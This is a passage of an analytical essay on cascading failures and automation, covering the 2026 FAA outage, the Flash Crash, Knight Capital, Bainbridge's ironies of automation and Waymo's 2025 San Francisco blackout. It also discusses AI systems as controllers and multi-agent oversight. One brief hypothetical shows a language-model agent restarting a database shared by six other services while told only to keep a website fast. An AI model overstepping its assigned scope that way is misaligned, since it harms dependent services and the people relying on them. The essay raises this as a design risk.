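The three companies involved explain the outage differently, and each has an interest in the answer. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new devices, says its equipment worked as L3Harris had configured it. Its chief executive added that a feature for sending data to many destinations at once was on but unnecessary, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded that the two types can work together if properly integrated, and that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by detecting the problem slowly.

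Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately. He also conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and response to the incident, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the investigation but denied Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

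The size of the disruption is also uncertain. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and said the stop did not cause all of them. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted roughly 9,100. By the following Monday, The Korea Times was reporting more than 18,000, which probably includes weekend cancellations.

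If Bedford's account is accurate, this is a clear example of how someone who knows one part of a system well can make the whole system worse. The technician was highly trained and had done the same job dozens of times. Calling someone who could check the fibre line might have stopped him from forcing the installation. But a call would not have fixed the design problem that let one router disturb 17 control centres, and another technician could have set off the same flood later.

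L3Harris's ownership of the network made the problem harder. Duffy complained of depending on "the network that they own and I operate on". The FAA could stop the aircraft by itself, but it relied on L3Harris to find and isolate the fault. L3Harris could repair the network but had no authority over the traffic that depended on it.

### Central command or local discretion

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems need to be run in two incompatible ways. If the parts are tightly coupled, there is no time to debate, so people need a central plan that they follow immediately. If the parts interact in complex and unexpected ways, a central plan will often be wrong, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise. Perrow thought one organisation could not work both ways at once, and concluded that serious accidents are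 inevitable, even if rare, in systems with both properties.

At Überlingen, a strict rule to obey TCAS would probably have saved both aircraft. In Ohio in 2003, operators had nearly an hour to respond but no rule that fit the situation, so they needed someone to question the alarm list.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations manage to combine central control with local decision-making. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which they called high-reliability organisations. On the carriers, officers gave orders by rank during routine work. When the pace rose, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank. For known emergencies, the crew had rehearsed assigned roles. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing that looked unsafe.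 Karl Weick suggested that shared training makes this possible. If people have learned the same priorities, a central authority can let them act alone and still expect their decisions to fit together.

One weakness of the reply is that the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that less reliable ones lacked the same habits. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found many close calls, and organisations with strong reasons not to learn from them. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that the Berkeley group's examples did not really face Perrow's dilemma, because they had more slack than he assumed. A peacetime carrier, for example, can slow or stop flight operations if conditions get too difficult. These organisations can still run short of slack, as happened when a carrier crew diverted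 a damaged aircraft and it ran out of fuel.

Leveson's objection is persuasive, but it also suggests a way out of the dilemma for systems that can create slack. In November 2026, the FAA quickly made one simple central decision, which was to stop departures at every airport. Controllers at each centre then decided how to use the radios and radar that still worked. Stopping departures loosened the coupling between the network and the traffic, which gave technicians hours to find a fault that nobody yet understood. A power grid can't pause in the same way, because generation and demand must always balance, and disconnecting customers can make matters worse, as it did in Spain.

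## When the cascade is faster than people

Few automated systems can pause as safely as US air traffic did in November 2026. Many cascades end before an operator has read the first alarm. If a system collapses in seconds and operators need minutes to agree on a plan, better coordination during the event can't prevent the collapse.

### The time budget

After the first detectable sign of trouble, people can still help only if

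time to detect + time to diagnose + time to agree + time to act < time budget

Acting includes the time the equipment takes to respond, so a quick decision to move a slow valve may still come too late.

The time available to respond can range from seconds to more than an hour. On 6 May 2010, the price of a widely traded American futures contract fell 1.7% in 15 seconds at the end of a slide now known as the Flash Crash, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 4 July 2025, a broken wire took a 400-kilovolt line out of service in the Czech Republic. Generation then dropped, and overloads were growing a couple of minutes after the line's loss, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). At the American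 broker Knight Capital, automatic e-mails about a software error began at 8:01 am on 1 August 2012, 89 minutes before the stock market opened and the error began to cost money, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes.

In the table, the time budgets come from these official accounts. All the other figures are illustrative guesses for a competent team.

| | Flash Crash, last plunge | Czech grid | Knight Capital, before the market opened |
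|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget (reported) | 15 seconds | about 2 minutes | 89 minutes |
| Detect (illustrative) | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Diagnose (illustrative) | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Agree (illustrative) | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Act (illustrative) | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Total | 1 minute 50 seconds | 6 minutes 30 seconds | 65 minutes |
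| Total without diagnosing or agreeing | 20 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds | 25 minutes |

The Czech figure covers only the time until the overloads grew, so operators also had however long the next line withstood its overload. Even so, a team that had to diagnose the problem and agree on a response would probably have been too late, though a team with a rehearsed action that was safe whatever the cause might have acted in time. Even a rehearsed action would have been too slow in the last plunge of the Flash Crash.

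A team's average response time can be a poor guide to how much time it needs. If a response takes anywhere from 2 to 10 minutes, with every value equally likely, the average is 6 minutes, but a team given 6 minutes will be late half the time. It needs 9.6 minutes to respond in time in 95% of cases.

### What automatic protection assumes

In load shedding, relays around the grid measure the frequency, which falls below its normal 50 Hz when generation can't meet demand, and disconnect a block of customers at each of several set values. They need no information about the cause and no contact with one another. The frequency initially falls, in hertz per second, at a rate of

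50 × shortage ÷ (2 × stored energy)

with the shortage in megawatts and the spinning generators' stored energy in megawatt-seconds.

Suppose a region uses 1,000 MW, of which it imports 100 MW. Its own power stations supply the other 900 MW and store 4,500 megawatt-seconds. If the region loses its connection to the grid, the frequency falls by about 0.56 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz after 1.8 seconds. At that frequency, relays signal breakers to disconnect 100 MW of customers. The breakers take 0.2 seconds to open, and the frequency levels off at about 48.9 Hz.

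If the region imports 600 MW instead, its own stations supply only 400 MW and store 2,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency falls by 7.5 Hz per second. By the time the first breakers open, a third of a second after the separation, the frequency has reached 47.5 Hz, the level at which power stations in this example disconnect to protect themselves.

The Czech grid had a similar problem. An overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected, the area's two remaining connections tripped, and the area became an electrical island. ENTSO-E found that the imbalance between generation and demand was too large for load shedding to stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed immediately.

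Load shedding also works only if the disconnected customers are net consumers. At noon, a district with many solar roofs may be exporting power, and disconnecting it would deepen the shortage.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had a trading pause aimed at stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Terrence Duffy, who chaired CME's parent company, described the pause to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). If stop orders would have moved the price of the main share-index contract by more than 6 points, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still cancel or change their orders and enter most kinds of new ones.

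A five-second trading pause helps when a price is falling because buyers are briefly missing and will return in that time, but it only delays a fall caused by real news. The regulators' joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Designers who let a line, generator or server disconnect automatically assume that the rest of the system can manage without it. The device that triggers the disconnection measures conditions only at its own equipment, so it cannot detect how many others are disconnecting at the same moment.

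### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, a pause for a whole market had very different results from the pauses that individual firms had set up for themselves.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. Orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm. At 2:32 pm, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to the official report's executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several programs and taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000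 contracts.

The program was a control loop whose setpoint was a share of trading volume. It interacted with the loops of high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell quickly and avoid holding large positions for long. These firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% target means selling 900 in the next. If the same contracts then circulate five times as fast, the program has to sell 4,500.

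Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. According to CME's Duffy, the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. One stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25. That drop triggered another stop order at 1,059, which pushed the price to 1,056.

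The exchange's automatic pause began at 2:45:28. Trading resumed five seconds later. The price steadied and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 pm, while prices were rising, which suggests that the interaction between trading programs did more damage than the sale alone. The evidence that the pause helped is a little weaker, because by Duffy's own account buyers had already begun to absorb the selling at 1,056, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause. The market also remained fragile. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*.

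In individual shares, automatic stops made matters worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45 pm, many of these systems paused at once. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms left the market. Others traded by hand but could cover only some shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

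Some sell orders then reached placeholder bids that firms had entered only to meet a requirement to quote prices. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00 pm, once staff had checked their data and systems.

Each firm was protecting itself sensibly, like the Virginia data centres that counted voltage dips. But CME's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, while the firms' pauses removed buyers and left sellers active. The CFTC and SEC concluded that one firm's withdrawal may have little effect, but that many firms withdrawing at once can cause a crisis. Duffy also blamed the New York Stock Exchange, whose rule for slowing trading in single shares diverted orders to markets with fewer buyers. CME had an interest in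 blaming another exchange, though the explanation fits the official finding. Regulators soon required all US markets to pause trading for five minutes in any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's staff had about 45 minutes after the market opened, and for most of that time they were trying to diagnose the problem. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, which describe the fault as follows:

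1. Knight installed new code in its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.
2. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, it still did.
3. Power Peg split large orders into small ones and had originally stopped when the large order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting step that told it when to stop, and had not retested the function.
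4. When the market opened at 9:30 am, the eighth server began sending small orders and did not stop when the large ones were complete.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information, so the loop had in effect lost its sensor. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight acquired unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

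Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened. But the positions were in an account that held several kinds of trade, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

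The older version was the dangerous one, although the trouble had started with the latest change and undoing that change is a reasonable first guess. Staff could have stopped the losses without knowing this, since disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it, and the SEC said Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on that decision.

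An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to order entry. If the positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Blocking new orders at the limit would have held up some legitimate ones, but that would have cost far less than the fault did.

In the 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so nobody detected the problem or began to diagnose it in that time.

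### Bainbridge's ironies

Even an operator who only has to disconnect a router may need skill. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes the operator's skill more important. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult. Automation also takes away the everyday practice that would prepare people for those tasks.

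Physical skill fades first in its finer points, such as how far to move a control and when. A formerly skilled operator who takes over may therefore make the process swing around its setpoint, and she may struggle to tell whether the fault or her own corrections caused it. Knowledge fades too, because people struggle to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

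Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who controlled a process manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who suddenly has to take over from automation starts without that knowledge, so they take longer to diagnose the problem, with little time left to act. Experiments on people kept out of the control loop partly support this.

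Having people watch the automation doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. In 2003, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room noticed for more than an hour that the alarms had failed.

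Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. It explains well why a takeover is hard, but doesn't measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly.

#### Three replies

One solution is to train operators. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Training also has to cover general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

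Another option is for the automation to hand over control gradually. Suppose a cooling pump is slowly failing and a controller compensates by opening a valve, which starts at 60% open and opens by one percentage point a minute. The pressure stays normal until the valve is fully open, 40 minutes later. An alarm when the valve reaches 80% would give the operator 20 minutes to prepare while the controller still holds the pressure. But automation that gets worse without warning can hide a failure, so Bainbridge wanted it to "fail obviously". A gradual handover therefore needs a clear warning at the start, and it only suits processes that give the operator minutes to respond.

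The third reply is to remove people from fast loops altogether, and Bainbridge agreed for the fastest failures. If a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, she wrote, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slightly slower failures, well-practised responses can give operators more time. Manual shutdown is an option if operators can safely leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

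But removing operators does not remove human error, as *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* points out. At Knight, the people who wrote, moved and installed the code made the important mistakes.

### Who should do what

The time budget and these cases suggest dividing the work by speed:

- Before an event, people set the margins, decide which protections to arm, and check how those protections affect each other.
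- In the first seconds, automation acts alone, under rules that the owners of neighbouring loops have already agreed on.
- Over the next few minutes, people take rehearsed actions that are safe whatever the cause.
- Over hours, people diagnose the fault, decide which losses to accept and restore service, as Spain's and Portugal's operators did after the blackout.

Operators can also change which protections are active during an event. In the 2025 Amazon outage, engineers switched off automatic failover because it was removing healthy equipment. They could do this safely because they had time to see what it was doing and someone had the authority to turn it off. People suit this slower work partly because they can vary their response to fit the case. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls this variability an indispensable asset.

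Even a slow decision may need a rule that people know in advance. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 pm level. They had hours to decide, but trading firms needed to predict the outcome during the crash. A firm that bought a share and sold it on could have one of the two trades cancelled and be left with an unexpected loss. According to the CFTC and SEC, this kind of uncertainty can make firms less willing to trade, which would have removed buyers when the market most needed them. The regulators therefore worked with the exchanges on clearer rules.

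### Protection for the wrong event

Dividing the work by speed fails if the automatic response was built for a different event. In Spain, load shedding responded correctly to falling frequency but worsened the overvoltage that was causing the collapse, and people had no time to correct it. The Czech load shedding was designed for the right kind of event but could not handle one that large.

The US market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger during the Flash Crash. They were set to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, 20% or 30% from the previous day's close. According to Duffy, the index fell just short of 10%, at a time of day when only the 20% level applied. Because the breakers tracked an average of share prices, they did not protect anyone selling an individual share for a penny.

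Settings can also become outdated. The first circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash, were set to halt trading when the index fell 250 points, then about 12%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The breakers halted trading for the first time in October 1997, and the exchanges then switched to percentages.

Coordinating protections in advance can also remove a safeguard that would have acted sooner. Until January 2008, CME had its own price limits for share-index futures, starting at 5%. It replaced them with the stock exchanges' levels of 10%, 20% and 30% so that all the markets would stop together. On 6 May 2010, the futures were already down more than 4% before the plunge began, so they would probably have reached the old 5% limit before the five-second pause. It is unclear whether stopping then would have helped, because sellers could have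 moved to the stock market, which would have had no matching halt.

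## AI systems as controllers

In July 2024, many of Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid because they were set to do so after three voltage dips in a minute. The utility did not know about this rule, but somebody had written it down, and the utility could have learned it by asking. A controller that runs on a learned model has no such written rule. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusted until the model did well on examples. Engineers can test the controller in thousands of situations, but they can't predict what it will do in a new one by reading the numbers.

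Even experts can struggle to explain what an AI system has just done. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told a conference in November 2026 that his team had asked an AI to take apart a web application. According to MeriTalk (2026), the AI found a way to run its own code on the target, but three testers with 20 years' experience each could not work out how it had done so.

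Learned controllers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. A hundred taxis driven by copies of one model may all respond to a broken traffic light in the same way, whereas human drivers would each make slightly different decisions.

The boundary of a control loop is less clear when the controller is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. Such an agent can act on anything its permissions allow, whereas a thermostat can only switch a radiator. An agent told to keep a website fast might restart a database that six other services also use, and that dependency might not appear on any diagram.

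Designers often have an AI system refer doubtful cases to a person. This is a sensible precaution for one machine, but if thousands of machines refer cases to the same few people, those people's attention becomes a shared resource that can run out.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

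The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the emergency services.

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| about 12:00 pm | some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way, which they have to move |
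| about 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| about 5:00 pm | confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | an ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | a dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
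| 6:00–8:00 pm | the city receives the most reports of stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest people had to retrieve it. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts stops rather than cars, and one car could stop several times. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals, and Waymo has not published a breakdown. The same cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

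The city's records are also incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

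Emergency dispatchers also had to queue on the telephone. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, much of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The cars were now taking up the attention of people who had no part in running them and who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly, as he had in June 2025 after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on the hotline without getting an effective response.

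CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the problem to a failure of mobile phone service, which cut the cars off from their base. This may have happened in places, but lost connections alone would not explain a surge of requests, because a car without a connection can't send one. Waymo told the same hearing that the surge had overwhelmed its remote staff.

### How a queue stops the cars

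A few extra requests per car can stop hundreds of cars, as a small calculation shows. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The other numbers in the calculation are illustrative.

Suppose a desk has 70 assistants, each answering two requests a minute, for a total of 140, and the fleet normally sends 100 a minute. If the requests are independent, chance alone will push them above 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000, so the desk looks well staffed.

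Suppose 800 cars are in an area without power, and each reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes. Cars elsewhere still need 100 answers a minute, which leaves 40 a minute for the cars in the blackout.

| Share of dark signals where a car sends a request | Requests a minute while all 800 cars are moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | very few | under a minute |
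| 20% | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 40% | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

At 20%, requests arrive twice as fast as the human assistants can answer them, so cars pile up. About 70 are waiting after two minutes and 250 after ten. Waiting cars block the streets and can't reach another signal, so requests become less frequent as more cars stop. The queue settles when 400 cars are still moving, because those send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer.

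Halving the share of signals that lead to a request would remove most of this queue. Adding 20 assistants would too, if they were available within minutes.

The calculation treats each car separately, which probably makes the problem look easier than it is. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which they moved mattered. Remote assistants who deal with one car at a time have no way to choose which to help first, even though helping a car at the front of a jam might free five cars and helping one at the back would free none.

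Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, because cars already out had to pass more dark signals on their way to park. This may partly explain why reports peaked after 5:55 pm.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the calculation, an early warning prevents hundreds of stops, and a lower share of requests removes the cause. But marking a region gives every car there the same information, so a mistake on the map would affect all of them at once.

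At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers. Its product director said the company could add remote assistants to match demand, though it evidently had not done so fast enough the previous December.

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles, summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026). Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, as a 2024 law requires. When local officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and their remote staff must meet new standards. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet if safety requires it.

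The two-minute rule works only if the cars can move. In the example with 400 stopped cars, each car waits ten minutes for an answer. An order to leave would send the other 400 towards the same few exits.

The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions, then approved a larger service area on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the December blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its trolleys. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope because safe driving is the DMV's responsibility (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Francisco had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority in its new rules. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), the first proposed decision, was set out in September. It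 covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, but has no section on outages.

The next jam may have a different cause. Over the July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Better handling of dark signals would not have prevented this.

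In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should make robotaxi companies show in advance that they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would shorten the queue for remote help, but an earthquake might also cut the connection to them, and cars would then need to get off the road safely on their own.

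Remote staff can make mistakes too. US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies in 2026, and all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. His office notes a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car that casts doubt on that claim.

### Agents that check other agents

If human attention is scarce, AI agents could check each other. This helps only if one agent's mistake does not spread to the rest.

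In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested how well teams of AI agents work when one agent is faulty, using models that are now several generations old. They planted errors in one agent's messages while each team wrote code, solved maths problems, translated or judged text. Some teams worked as a chain, some as a group of equals, and some as a hierarchy in which one agent directed two others that also talked to each other. The hierarchies lost 5.5% of their performance, while the other two structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. When agents could challenge each other's work, or an extra agent inspected the messages, the teams recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

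*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of team structure, task and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents that worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and a central coordinator limited this to 4.4. Central coordination improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, which agents can divide into parallel parts, but on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

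Handling a cascade looks more like the planning tasks, since each action changes the readings that the next decision depends on. A team of agents might therefore be good at searching logs but poor at choosing what to switch off. The experiments also leave out Waymo's problem. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty and left the others working, but in a blackout every copy of the model meets the same unfamiliar situation, and an inspector built on that model may share its blind spot. The coordinator can also become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote assistants did.

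Agents that diagnose computer outages could spare on-call engineers that work. In *OpenRCA*, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models the records of 335 failures in large software systems and asked for details such as the faulty component and the cause of the failure. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5, solved about 11% of the cases. Models have improved a lot since then, so the score is only of historical interest.

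The design of the test matters more for cascades, because the agents analysed stored records that didn't change while they worked, and their actions couldn't make things worse. Early AI diagnostic systems also coped with static tests, but not with live incidents. A higher score on stored failures would show that an agent can find a cause, but not that it can do so while engineers are restarting servers and changing the evidence. To test that, researchers would have to let agents act on a running copy of a service and count the new faults they cause as well as the ones they find.

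### Tracing a failure through people and machines

Designers can look for such problems before they build anything. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the AI system side by side, each as a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
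2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. List general ways in which each exchange could fail, for example because the output is wrong, changes too often or takes too long to understand.
4. Make those failures specific to the system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

One hypothetical example is an air traffic system in which an AI recommends the order of landings. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. After an aircraft declared a fuel emergency, a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

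In the invented case, an aircraft needs an unplanned landing and the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. Larwood and colleagues find two bad outcomes. The controller may learn to ignore the system, or may accept its advice without understanding it. They also find two possible causes. The traffic may be unlike anything the designers planned for, or small changes in the data may keep reshuffling the recommended order.

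A simple remedy for the second cause is to make the system wait for a larger change before it revises its advice. Otherwise, if one unstable system feeds another, a small fluctuation at the start of the chain may become a large one at the end.

The method organises an analysis, but the paper doesn't test whether analysts who use it find more problems. It could have helped at Waymo, because "the assistant's answer comes late" is an obvious failure to list, and tracing it forward leads to a stopped car, a blocked lane and a dispatcher on hold. But the diagram shows one person and one machine, and a single car waiting for an answer looks harmless. The danger becomes clear only when analysts consider how many cars will wait at the same time. For each exchange, they would also need to ask what could make every copy of the machine do this at once and who else relies on the same person.

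### Did AI-driven patching cause the outages of November 2026?

People also disagree about whether the computer failures of November 2026 shared a cause. Within several days, Microsoft's email, flights across the United States, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency all had trouble. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack. He said the outages came from many organisations patching and upgrading old systems, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "'It's not fine'".

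Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI was also a factor. He said it now finds security flaws in enormous numbers of systems so quickly that companies and agencies feel pressure to fix them immediately, often all at once.

The mechanism is plausible. Applying one urgent patch is safer than leaving the flaw open, but each patch might break something, and when there are many, the engineers who would fix it are busy with the others. These engineers are in the same position as the remote assistants in the robotaxi queue.

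The causes that the organisations gave fit it only partly.

| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Apple | an internal update |
| NSA | scheduled routine maintenance |
| air traffic network | a newly installed router |
| JPMorgan Chase | an internal software bug |
| Microsoft | a hidden defect that overloaded servers under certain conditions |

Apple's update and the NSA's maintenance might have included security patches, but neither organisation said so. The router was part of a planned move from copper lines to optical fibre. A patch could have exposed the bugs at JPMorgan and Microsoft, though neither company's statement suggests this. Clayton's wording covers every kind of upgrade, so it fits more of the cases than Warner's claim, but it explains less.

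Researchers and executives disagreed about whether the outages had a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a common supplier, update or dependency such as AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University wanted an investigation and asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could be sure it was not an attack. Analysts at the consultancy Forrester attributed the outages to ordinary failures in very complex systems (ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*).

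Marlin's argument depends on how often large outages normally happen. If outages are independent and average one every two weeks, the chance that some calendar week in a year has six or more is below one in 1,000. If they average three every two weeks, the chance is about one in five. Both rates are invented, but the difference between the results shows that nobody can call the cluster improbable without knowing the usual rate.

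Karas's team at CISA compared the number of network outages in one week with the previous 52, and Karas said the total was up a little but not significantly. This is the best evidence against an unusual wave, but he gave no figures, and a nationwide halt to flights counts the same as any other outage in such a total. He was also speaking on a Wednesday about "last week", so the count may have missed the failures at JPMorgan on Monday and at Apple on Tuesday.

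The number of outages doesn't show what caused them, and AI-driven patching might have contributed to several even in a week with a normal total. The claim would be more convincing if change records showed that more outages than usual began within hours of a security patch, and that AI tools had found the flaws those patches fixed. Nobody has published such records, so for now the claim is a reasonable suspicion.

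### Does "human in the loop" describe anything?

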